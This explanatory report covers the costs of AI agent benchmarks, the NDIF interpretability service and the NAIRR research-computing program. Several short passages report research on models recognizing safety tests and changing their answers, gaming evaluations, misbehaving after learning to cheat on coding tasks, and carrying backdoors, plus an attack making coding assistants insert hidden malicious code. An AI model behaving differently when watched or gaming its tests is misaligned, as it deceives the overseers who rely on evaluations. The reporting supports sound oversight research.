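*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), the newest large example, had fairly stable results and cost three times as much as HAL. A team led by Meta released the benchmark in November 2026, with 341 theorems from 24 advanced mathematical sources. The agent has to write each proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, which makes grading cheap and strict. But the proofs are long, and the median accepted solution from the best model, GPT-6 Astra, was about 300 lines.

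Nine models attempted every theorem once, with a limit of $200 per attempt. The 3,069 runs cost $125,606, or about $41 each, 22 times HAL's average. Arnal and colleagues calculated these costs from published prices, so their bills may have differed.

Failed runs accounted for 62% of the spending. An agent that finds a proof can stop, while one that is stuck may keep going until it reaches the limit, and the software usually prevented an agent from giving up before it had spent a tenth of its budget. The average failure therefore cost about $57 and the average success $28. The 59 theorems that no model could prove cost almost $30,000 in total. Evaluators can't avoid all of this expense, because finding the limits of current models requires testing them on tasks they can't do.

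To see how much luck affected the results, the team ran two of the models three times on 72 of the theorems. For each model, 69 of the 72 theorems had the same result in all three runs. Agents can check their own proofs in Lean and keep trying, which may explain why they were much more consistent here than on customer service tasks. Evaluators can use a small trial like this to find out whether they need to repeat the whole benchmark.

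A full test of one model can also be fairly cheap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proved 180 theorems for about $4,000 in total. Claude Fable 5 proved 181, but it typically cost more than eight times as much as the cheapest model on the theorems that all nine models proved.

### How far the cost can come down

Question-and-answer tests turned out to be much larger than they needed to be. In 2022, Stanford researchers spent roughly $100,000 in fees and computing to run 30 models through HELM, a broad set of such tests. Hugging Face reports that Yotam Perlitz and colleagues later showed that 100 to 200 times less compute was enough to rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group cut a popular exam from 14,000 questions to 100 and could still estimate scores to within about 2%.

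Agent benchmarks can't be cut nearly as much. They have fewer tasks, and cutting a 50-task benchmark by the same proportion as that exam would leave less than one task. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried a less drastic cut on results from HAL, which Ndzomga helped build, and from another leaderboard. If every agent solves a task, or none does, the task can't help to rank them. In a standard model from educational testing, the information a task gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an agent solves it. That is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and only 0.09 at 10% or 90%. Ndzomga therefore kept only the tasks that agents had solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts.

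This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. The agents' rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.93 to 0.95. However, someone first has to run 5 to 15 agents on every task to find out which tasks are of medium difficulty. One benchmark had only four such tasks, too few for the method to work.

A more serious problem is that the short version predicts an agent's rank much better than its actual score. Rank is enough for choosing between two coding assistants, but a safety researcher may want to know whether any agent can yet carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, and can't learn that from a ranking. The method also drops the tasks that almost no agent can do, even though a new ability would show up there first.

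Evaluators can also save money by stopping a run once its outcome is almost certain. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that took 45 steps to fix a bug but had made the only necessary change by step 23. They trained a small program on records of earlier agents to predict when a run was almost certain to succeed or fail, and stopped it there. On three benchmarks, this saved 13% to 26% of steps and changed success rates by one or two percentage points on average. It reduced the text that the models had to read by even more, up to 44%, because the record of a task is longest in its last steps.

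The program was better at predicting failure than success, which is useful because failures used most of the AutoformBench budget. It has not been shown to do the same for mathematical proofs, and it was less effective with scaffolds it had not seen before. Stopping a run early could also hide the kind of behavior found in HAL's logs, such as an agent paying with the wrong card.

Evaluators can combine these methods. Removing 58% of the tasks, the median in Ndzomga's study, and then saving 26% of the cost of the rest would cut the total by about 70%, bringing the $320,000 comparison down to roughly $100,000. That saving is useful but much smaller than what is possible with question-and-answer tests. Hugging Face found no general way to shrink benchmarks in which each task involves training a model.

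Evaluators can instead simplify the test and accept a less informative result. OpenAI's simpler version of PaperBench checks the agent's code without running it, which cuts the cost to about $4,200. Its scores correlate only weakly (0.48) with scores on the full version, so it can give an early hint but can't replace the full test.

Sharing results avoids paying for the same runs twice. Companies, universities, auditors and journalists may all test the same model on the same benchmark, but each usually publishes little more than a final score. The EvalEval Coalition has created Every Eval Ever, a common format for complete results, so that others can reuse them. Ndzomga's study and EarlyEval both relied on records that earlier evaluators released. But old records can't show how a new model behaves, and publishing tasks with their answers makes it easier for future agents to cheat.

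### Falling prices and harder tests

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined old price lists with test results from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. The programming estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only 13 data points.

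Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The best models were larger and wrote out much more reasoning, which outweighed the fall in the price per token. Across all the models in the data, the cost of a test stayed level or went up. Falling prices therefore help researchers who want to study last year's abilities, but they did not make it cheaper to keep up with the frontier.

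The data leave out the newer agent benchmarks, and some more recent prices appear lower. Shi and colleagues report that running three leading models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in June 2026 cost between $715 and $935 each, or less than $2 a task. The most expensive agent in HAL's records had cost $32 a task on a 50-task sample of the same benchmark. The scaffolds were different, so the comparison is rough, but testing a leading model on that benchmark has probably become much cheaper.

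Evaluators lose some of that saving because they have to switch to harder benchmarks, such as AutoformBench at $41 a run, once models can solve most of an existing one. Their costs will stay high as long as they need tasks that the best models can barely do.

### Can anyone outside the companies afford it?

Hugging Face warns that if only companies with frontier-scale budgets can produce reliable results on the most expensive benchmarks, the firms that build AI systems will also be their main evaluators. Outsiders would have to trust much of what the companies reported. Gundlach and colleagues raise a similar concern, writing that high costs have already shifted testing toward private firms such as Artificial Analysis, which publish only part of what they learn.

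Most of the tests in HAL are much cheaper than this suggests. Ndzomga calculated what it cost to put one agent through each benchmark:

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves programming-contest problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces published research | 45 | $66 | $510 |
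| SciCode | Writes scientific code | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using web search | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes software bugs | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Completes tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The medians add up to $790. A professor who wanted to know how reliably three agents fix bugs could run the 50-task benchmark eight times on each for about $3,900, which would fit in an ordinary award. Many questions about AI can be answered with a study of this size, which tests one kind of behavior in a few models, with enough repeats to trust the answer.

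However, the medians include many cheap models. At the highest price in the table, the same bug-fixing study would cost $38,400. Outsiders are most likely to run short of money when they test the most capable models on the longest tasks, which are the most informative tests of what frontier AI can do. They would also have to pay for new tests each time a model came out. A single university can afford a careful study of a particular question, but it would struggle to test every important model as it was released.

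Some obstacles would remain even with more money. OpenAI wanted to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its PaperBench study but couldn't finish the runs because Anthropic limited how many requests OpenAI could send. A university can expect limits at least as strict unless the company gives it special access.

### Evaluation as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. National defense is the usual example. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that a widely used benchmark is also a public good, and that private organizations will therefore spend too little on it. In its model, a developer keeps improving its benchmark until one more dollar of work brings in only one more dollar of income. If the developer captures a fifth of the benchmark's value to society, it stops when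 another dollar of work would still be worth $5 to society.

Esposito and Zhang also argue that benchmarks become less useful as models improve, because easy questions no longer distinguish between them and only a few experts can write harder ones. This work can be slow. PaperBench's makers spent several weeks on the grading criteria for each paper, with help from one of that paper's authors. Esposito and Zhang's own evidence comes from micro1, a company that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI, where the hardest quarter of tasks carried a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter did.

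Esposito and Zhang want governments to fund permanent evaluation institutes, modeled on bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which maintains measurement standards for the United States. The institutes would keep their current test questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them, but publish how they choose experts, check for leaks and retire old questions. The law would protect the institutes from the companies whose models they test. A federally funded institute would also need protection from the government, as Brandi Geurkink has argued about public computing.

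The economic argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much governments should spend. The conclusion that private spending is too low follows from the assumption that test makers capture only part of the value they create. Esposito and Zhang list the size of that share as a question for future research. Their data also come from a company that would probably gain if governments hired more expert evaluators.

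Their proposal is mainly about creating and maintaining benchmarks, and somebody would still have to pay to run them. Repeating the $320,000 HAL comparison every three months would cost about $1.3 million a year, and running AutoformBench as often would add $500,000. The total is about as much as nine ordinary NSF awards. Those awards end after a few years, but a leaderboard needs money for as long as companies keep releasing models.

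## Looking inside large models: the National Deep Inference Fabric

Benchmarks measure what a model does, but explaining its behavior often requires examining its internal calculations, which is called interpretability research. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers, often dozens of them, update one after another. The model uses the final list to predict the next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with each text, unlike the model's parameters, which are fixed once training ends.

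### Reading and changing activations

A researcher can learn some things about a model just by reading its activations. For example, she can record them while the model tells the truth and while it lies, then train a small program called a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information about lying, but the model may not use that information. To find out whether it does, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes.

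Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *NNsight and NDIF*. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, with the words "The truth is the" and set three numbers in a middle layer to 10. This made the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth".

Activation patching is a more systematic way to do this. The researcher runs the model on two sentences that differ only in a name, then copies activations from the first run into the second, one place at a time. If copying an activation makes the model give the same answer it gave for the first sentence, that part of the model probably carries information about the name.

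An ordinary API allows none of this. The company's machines compute the activations and soon discard them. Companies have commercial reasons to keep activations private, and the standard software for serving a model to many customers was built to return text.

Evaluators who can't see a model's activations may be unable to interpret their own tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no extreme misbehavior in preliminary tests of one of Anthropic's models, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's real tendencies without many more experiments. When Anthropic suppressed an internal pattern associated with being tested, the model misbehaved moderately more often. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes both accounts and guesses that Apollo lacked access to the model's internals.

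### The award to Northeastern University

Open-weight models give outsiders this access, but academics have mostly studied weak ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the best model examined in each of 184 interpretability papers from a recent review of the field. Among papers since February 2023, 61% used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Much better open-weight models were available by then, but the team suspected that many researchers lacked the hardware or engineering skills to run them.

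In 2024 NSF gave Northeastern University in Boston $9 million to address this problem by building the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Inference means running a trained model, and "deep" refers to access to its internal layers. Northeastern's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* explains that running a separate copy of a large model for every scientist would be too expensive. NDIF would run shared copies, and scientists would send experiments to them from a laptop.

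David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern who previously worked on search at Google, leads the project. In NSF's announcement, he called the workings of large language models one of the most pressing mysteries in science and said NDIF would "democratize scientific access to the largest open AI models." The project includes a training program for people in other fields who want to study AI, developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

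NDIF was to run on DeltaAI, an NSF-funded system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. DeltaAI has 608 H100 GPUs, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network*. By 2026 NDIF's website instead named Delta, an older NCSA system that has since gained newer GPUs, while NSF still mentioned DeltaAI. One possible reason for the change is memory. Each machine in DeltaAI has four 96-gigabyte GPUs, so the largest Llama model would need three of them, but it fits on one of Delta's newest machines.

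The award averages $2.25 million a year, or about 11 ordinary NSF awards of $200,000. Since NSF already pays for the supercomputers, much of this money probably goes to staff. NDIF lists three software engineers and an outreach manager, along with Bau and four other professors.

### How an experiment runs

A researcher first installs NNsight, the project's free software library, and downloads an outline of the model, which fits on a laptop because it contains the model's structure but not its parameters. The researcher then writes the experiment in PyTorch, the programming toolkit most AI researchers already use. The "truth" experiment takes three lines of code: one to start the run, one to set the three numbers, and one to save the model's output.

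In the design Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight turns these instructions into an "intervention graph" before carrying them out. The graph is a list of operations and where each one connects to the model. Some connections copy a number out of the model, and others put a changed number back in. An operation can't alter a layer using a number that the model computes only after that layer, because the calculation would then depend on its own result.

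The laptop sends the graph to NDIF's server, which passes it to the machines where the model is already loaded. A very large model is split among many GPUs, each of which gets the whole graph and does its share of the work. The model then runs as usual, with the researcher's operations inserted at the right points. Other people can use the same copy of the model because each experiment's changes apply only to that experiment and do not alter the shared parameters.

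The server sends back only what the researcher asked to save, which saves time because the full set of activations is large. The biggest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, has 126 layers, and each one produces 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a 2,000-token text produces about 65 megabytes of activations per layer, or 8 gigabytes in total. Downloading them all at 60 megabytes a second would take more than two minutes. If the researcher only wants to know how much a change affected the answer, the server can calculate that and return a single number.

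Earlier systems offered only part of this. Anthropic's internal tool, Garçon, lets researchers insert any code, so users can't safely share one copy of the model and each needs a separate one. Petals, a volunteer network, splits a model among many people's computers. To change an activation, a researcher has to download it, edit it and send it back before the model can continue.

### What sharing saves

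A model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a laboratory would need at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs just to load it. At $2 per GPU-hour, running eleven GPUs all year costs about $193,000, roughly the annual budget of an ordinary NSF award. The actual cost would probably be higher, because these GPUs usually come in machines of eight and the laboratory would have to rent two machines, for about $280,000.

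Ten laboratories with their own copies of the model would need at least 110 GPUs, most of which would be idle most of the time because interpretability experiments are often very short. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B with their own GPUs, loading the model took 6 seconds and running 32 examples took a third of a second. Ten laboratories could therefore share one copy without often delaying each other.

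The team also measured how long experiments took through NDIF, using models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On a researcher's own machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF had almost no loading time, but sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Waiting for other users would add to NDIF's times, and a researcher who loads a model once and works on it all day would save less time by using NDIF.

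NDIF ran models about as fast as Petals and was much faster at activation patching, because it didn't have to send activations back and forth. Sharing therefore saves time and money, but mainly on large models. Someone studying a billion-parameter model can do just as well with one GPU.

Models larger than Llama are also cheap to study once they are running. *vLLM-Lens* (2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute's researchers tried three lie-detecting probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters. This took under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs, which would cost about $2.40 at $2 per GPU-hour. The hard part for a university is getting 16 connected GPUs at once and making the software work across them.

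### Use by 2026

NDIF is free to use. NDIF's *The Fabric* says the project's NSF-funded computers are for researchers and educators with an American affiliation or collaborator, though anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware. People who don't program can use Workbench, a website that has been in public testing since October 2025.

In April 2026 NDIF listed 32 papers that had used the service. Its home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, gives a figure of more than 110, but this includes papers that used NNsight, so many of the researchers probably used their own GPUs. *NDIF* (2026), a conference abstract from the project's team, mentions studies of how models represent the same concept in different languages, how they process sentences, and whether they can keep track of what other people believe.

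The home page lists the service's hardware as one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. Two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, were marked "hot", which presumably means they were loaded and ready. The 405-billion-parameter Llama and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, were "warm", so users probably had to wait for them to load.

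NDIF can't keep every model loaded because its GPU memory is limited. A machine with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes. Loading the largest Llama leaves 318 gigabytes, and DeepSeek R1 needs 671 even at one byte per parameter, so the machine can hold only one of the two at a time.

NDIF has been working on letting users choose other models. In September 2025 it invited researchers to try "hot-swapping", which loads a model on request, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* now advertises this for checkpoints too. A researcher could use it to follow how an ability develops during the training of one of Ai2's fully open models. However, the service is cheap because users share models, and they share less as they request more models.

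### Funding after April 2028

The award runs from May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NSF committed $1.6 million at first and had raised this to $6.2 million by August 2025. If that total is still current, about $2.8 million of the announced $9 million has yet to be committed. There was no public sign of a successor award by December 2026.

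NNsight and the server software are open source, so both would remain available after the award ends. But the service needs GPUs, engineers, and ongoing updates to support new models. A doctoral student who started in autumn 2026 and planned a thesis around NDIF could lose access halfway through.

Less than a year after the award began, *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and two colleagues, 2025) recommended that the federal government provide sustained funding for NDIF and similar projects, and that NSF, DOE and the Defense Department provide dedicated computing for interpretability. Bau and McGrath had an interest in the outcome, since Bau runs NDIF and Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. But a single copy of a model costs $193,000 a year, which is a good reason to fund shared infrastructure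 regardless of who runs it.

### Open-weight models only

NDIF can't offer closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four to ten months, depending on the estimate. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, studied GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the best open-weight model at its release and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

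The gap looks wider on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers of open models may be tuning them to the public tests, so the private figure is probably the better guide to how closely an open model resembles a frontier one.

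The models NDIF keeps ready are much further behind. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Some newer models are too big for NDIF's best machine. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1,400 gigabytes.

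American researchers also depend heavily on Chinese companies for open-weight models. In early 2025 Bau and colleagues complained that interpretability research on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, was concentrated on DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave no access to the internals of its own. OpenAI has since released open-weight reasoning models, and NDIF offers one with 20 billion parameters. But of the top four models in Artificial Analysis's comparison of open-weight models in late 2026, only Amazon's Ergo is American. The others come from Moonshot, Tencent and InclusionAI.

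### Do the findings apply to closed models?

There are good reasons to expect some findings about open models to carry over to closed ones. As far as outsiders can tell, both have the same basic design and go through the same kind of pre-training. An open model that is six months behind may also resemble a closed model that millions of people were using six months ago.

Researchers can use open models to repeat experiments first done on closed ones. Jan Betley and colleagues, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, had found that models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behavior when asked. *Interim Research Report* describes an attempt to repeat this on Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. Several of the results held up. The researchers could also produce some of the trained behavior by adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, which nobody outside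 OpenAI could have tried on GPT-4o.

One result did not hold up in Gemma 3, which could not report that it had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behavior. The researchers suggested that the original finding might have been luck or that Gemma 3 might be too small, but they couldn't tell which. This is a common problem when an open model and a closed one give different results.

Model size does seem to affect some behavior. *vLLM-Lens* cites 2026 research that found signs that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, was gaming its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 could tell when it was being tested, but did not find the same in smaller models. A laboratory limited to a 70-billion-parameter model might have concluded that open models didn't do this.

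Open models of similar ability can also behave differently. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, measured how often three Chinese models recognized a safety test and adjusted their answers. The rate was 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. A researcher who studied only DeepSeek's model would have badly misjudged Kimi, and there is no reason to think they would have judged Claude any better.

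The differences between open and closed models may grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback, which developers of open models have much less of. Such training might change a model's internal representations as well as its abilities, and outsiders would have no way to check whether it had.

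Methods probably carry over better than particular findings. A company can take a probe design that worked on Llama and train a new probe on its own model, and outsiders can test companies' claims on models that everyone can inspect. For example, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also started to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, reran the experiment openly, releasing their code and some of the checkpoints. But to find out whether a particular version of Claude detects when it is being tested, someone has to examine that version's internals.

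Bau and colleagues propose a way for outsiders to do that without getting a copy of the model. A company would run a service like NDIF on its own machines, let researchers send in experiments, and return the requested activations while keeping the parameters secret. It could also monitor what researchers did and limit how much they downloaded.

Download limits would give real protection against copying. Someone could calculate a layer's parameters from enough recordings of its inputs and outputs, but the recordings would take up roughly as much space as the parameters. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, copying an 810-gigabyte model this way would take more than two years. The limit would do less to protect a model's design, which a competitor could learn about from far less data. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider such a service technically feasible and have urged companies to offer one,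 but in April 2026 NDIF still said outsiders could not see the internal calculations of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

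## Shared computing for researchers: the National AI Research Resource

NDIF runs on supercomputers that NSF had already paid for. NAIRR is meant to offer similar help to academics who need more GPUs than their university owns, through free time on federally funded computers and through cloud credits, model access and software that companies donate.

### From a $2.6 billion plan to a $35 million center

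The program began when Congress passed a law in 2020 requiring NSF and the White House science office to form a task force. According to NSF, the task force's members came from government, universities and private organizations. They included Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of Ai2, and Dan Stanzione, director of the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC).

In its January 2023 final report, the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that, $2.25 billion, would pay for computing, data and other resources in three rounds of $750 million. An organization to run the program would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year. One round, spent entirely on GPU time at $2 an hour, would have bought about five training runs of 10²⁶ operations each, so on paper the plan was big enough to bring public researchers near the frontier.

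Congress didn't provide that money, and in January 2024 NSF started a pilot with the resources it could gather. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, the launch announcement, listed 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations as partners. NSF mostly reused supercomputers it was already funding. DOE offered time on Summit, which it has since retired.

Supporters in Congress tried to write NAIRR into law through the CREATE AI Act. They introduced it in 2023, and after it failed to pass, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced it in March 2025. As of December 2026, there was no public sign that it had become law. Even with the act in place, Congress would have had to appropriate the money for GPUs separately. But Biden administration officials had argued that a law was important because a full NAIRR would need so much funding, FedScoop reported.

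NSF went ahead without the act. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a "lean and sustainable" operation for NAIRR, and that September NSF asked for proposals to run it. A year later, NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which is working with TACC.

The award totals $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, a little over a tenth of what the task force wanted for running costs. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), offered one award of up to $35 million for up to five years, and the San Diego center's announcement, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), gives the same terms. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the money would come from the agency's normal appropriations.

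None of the funding for the new operations center will buy computing for researchers. Under the terms of the call, the center may not do research, buy or run the machines that scientists use, or hold competitions to choose them. Its staff will build a single website for all the resources, train and support users, and gradually take over work that separate teams did during the pilot. NSF will review their performance after two years and may renew the award for another five. Because renewal is not guaranteed, the title of Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) is optimistic. Still, researchers can plan a three-year project with more certainty than before, since the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

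The name is also changing, presumably because of the order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*, a UC San Diego article (Hoke, 2026), expands NAIRR as "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing". NSF has kept the old name elsewhere.

### How a researcher gets time

Applicants must belong to an American institution and have a project that involves AI. In practice, they also need funding from another source. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, universities, nonprofits, government agencies and laboratories, and small companies with federal grants may apply. Most of the machines are open to people who aren't US citizens. Applicants must make their results public, and NAIRR posts each project's leader, title and abstract online.

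*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to get access. A start-up project gives a team up to three months on one machine. The applicant fills in a form, may attach a page of explanation, and gets an answer within two weeks. A full research project lasts up to a year and requires a three-page proposal. Teachers can request computing for a course, and a few teams can enter "deep partnerships", working closely with a particular supplier.

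At least two reviewers assess each full proposal, in monthly rounds. A committee with a representative from every supplier then matches the successful projects to machines, and may grant less than requested if a machine is oversubscribed. According to the NAIRR Pilot's website, a request sent by the 15th of one month usually gets a decision by the end of the next. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a training session for applicants, allow up to three months for a decision, plus one to three weeks to get an account working. A team should therefore expect to wait two to four months, which is still quicker than getting an NSF award.

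Reviewers spend much of their effort checking how applicants calculated the computing time they request. Michael and Middelkoop give applicants an example of a weak request, for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The team cited earlier experiments that took 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours each but never explained how many it planned to run. In a request that Michael and Middelkoop call excellent, the applicants asked for enough time for 200 training runs across four tasks, based on the 500 A100-hours per run they had measured in earlier work.

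A full request needs measurements, which favors applicants who have already run something similar. A professor with four gaming graphics cards may not have done so. Teams can use the start-up track, which NAIRR added in 2025, to take those measurements.

### What an allocation pays for

NAIRR sets no upper limit on requests, so there is no standard size. The excellent example is a request for 50,000 GPU-hours at Purdue University and 25,000 hours on a different kind of AI chip in San Diego. The GPU-hours alone would cost $100,000 at $2 an hour and would keep all 64 A100s on Purdue's machine busy for a month, so this is probably one of the larger requests.

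The studies in earlier sections give an idea of what 50,000 GPU-hours can do. The estimates come from different kinds of GPU and are only rough:

| Study | GPU-hours needed | What 50,000 would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Testing three lie-detecting probes on a trillion-parameter model | about 1 | tens of thousands of tests |
| Training Pythia-1B | 1,700 | 29 runs |
| Training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia | 16,000 | 3 runs |
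| Keeping the largest Llama 3.1 loaded on 11 GPUs for a year | 96,000 | 6 months |
| Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | about 1% of a run |

A doctoral student with this allocation could train the 6.9-billion-parameter model twice, once with a suspect batch of data and once without it, and have time left for a third run to check the result. Few university laboratories could do that on their own machines. The student could also do almost any interpretability experiment on a large open-weight model, if NAIRR's suppliers could offer enough connected GPUs at once.

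One of the deep partnerships, with NVIDIA, may solve the problem of getting access to connected GPUs. Granted reports that NVIDIA offers teams at least four DGX machines for a month or more. At eight GPUs per machine, that is at least 32 GPUs, or about 23,000 GPU-hours over a month. With 80 gigabytes or more on each GPU, a team could load a trillion-parameter model, or even a compressed version of Kimi K3, which is too big for NDIF.

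Some researchers need money for API fees instead. Another of Michael and Middelkoop's good examples is a request for $16,000 of OpenAI credits to answer the public's questions about a scientific dataset for a year. The request misstates the monthly bill as $1,335, which should be $1,375. That $16,000 would also pay to run about 20 agents through the seven benchmarks in Ndzomga's list at their median cost, but it would cover less than half of the careful bug-fixing study of three agents at the highest recorded price.

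### Who uses it and for what

NAIRR reached more than 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months, or about 22 a month. Over the next year it added about 40 a month, bringing the total to about 900 by the middle of 2026. NSF counts more than 800 research projects.

NAIRR has taken on about 360 teams a year, a small number for a national program. NSF funds roughly 8,500 proposals a year across all fields, though many scientists don't need GPUs. The pilot also had no help desk of its own and could hardly have served ten times as many teams.

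It is less clear whether the program reaches people who had no computing before. NSF says NAIRR has users in all 50 states, but that could be true with only one team at each state's largest university. In Allen and Taufer's figures for the older national systems, R1 universities had 71% of the users and about three-quarters of the computing time, so the average R1 user took only about a fifth more time than the average user from elsewhere. Most of the imbalance must therefore come from who becomes a user. Some imbalance was inevitable, because R1 universities also do most of the country's academic research.

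If that pattern holds for NAIRR, better training and a simpler website could widen access more than changing how reviewers divide computing time. The operations center is supposed to provide both. Allen and Taufer also warn about timing, because NSF's award for ACCESS, the larger program for shared computing, is due to end in 2027. Researchers in computing fields other than AI depend on ACCESS and may not find a replacement in NAIRR.

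Much of NAIRR's computing goes to scientists who use AI to study other subjects. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five projects. One uses AI to identify farm pests, and another uses it to plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. The other three, including NDIF, study AI itself. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that an attacker could make coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. Researchers at Cornell measured how well models tie and untie knots in a simulated world, and found that performance fell as the knots got more complex.

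NSF chose those five for an anniversary article, so three out of five is probably too high for the program as a whole. The program's six focus areas suggest a much lower share. Three concern the use of AI in other research, such as automated laboratories and simulations, and two cover open-source tools and training people. The sixth combines AI for scientific discovery with "interpretability, security and trust", so only half of it is about understanding AI systems. If projects were spread evenly, that half would account for about one in twelve, or some 70 of the 800. The true share is probably between these two figures, and even 70 projects would be a useful amount of independent research.

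The focus areas have changed since the program began. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) shows that in May 2024 one of them was research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy". By September 2025, the word "safety" had been removed and "interpretability" added. Researchers who want to test whether a model cheats can still apply under "trust", but the new wording gives reviewers less reason to favor the project than the 2024 wording did.

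### Regional hubs and state clusters

NSF next plans to persuade others to pay for computers through a $100 million program of state and regional hubs, announced in August 2026. It expects to make about ten awards of $4 million to $12 million each, spread over five years, according to the call for proposals, *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026). Each hub is a group of universities and colleges, ideally with companies, foundations and the state government as members. The group has to find all the money for computing, while NSF will pay for coordination, technical staff and training for teachers.

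The first proposals were due on 4 November 2026, so no hub existed by December. The call allows one award per state or region, and applicants must show that they already have the computing or are acquiring it, which will be easier for rich states. A group that can't raise the money for machines won't get the NSF money for staff, although it can apply for a smaller planning grant.

There is still a good argument for paying for staff, because a cluster without engineers is hard for a beginner to use. In slides for a March 2026 workshop held by CASC (2026), an association of academic computing centers, Scotty Strachan of a Nevada computing project complained that university administrations "invest in shiny stuff, not professionals", and that the teams who run research computing are small and unstable. But Strachan also called earlier NSF programs for poorly funded states "statewide forced marriages",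 and the rule of one hub per state could produce more of them.

The hubs' stated goals are access to computing, scientific discovery with AI, and a trained workforce. These goals do not include research on AI systems themselves, so people who do that research will have to rely on the computing available to researchers in general.

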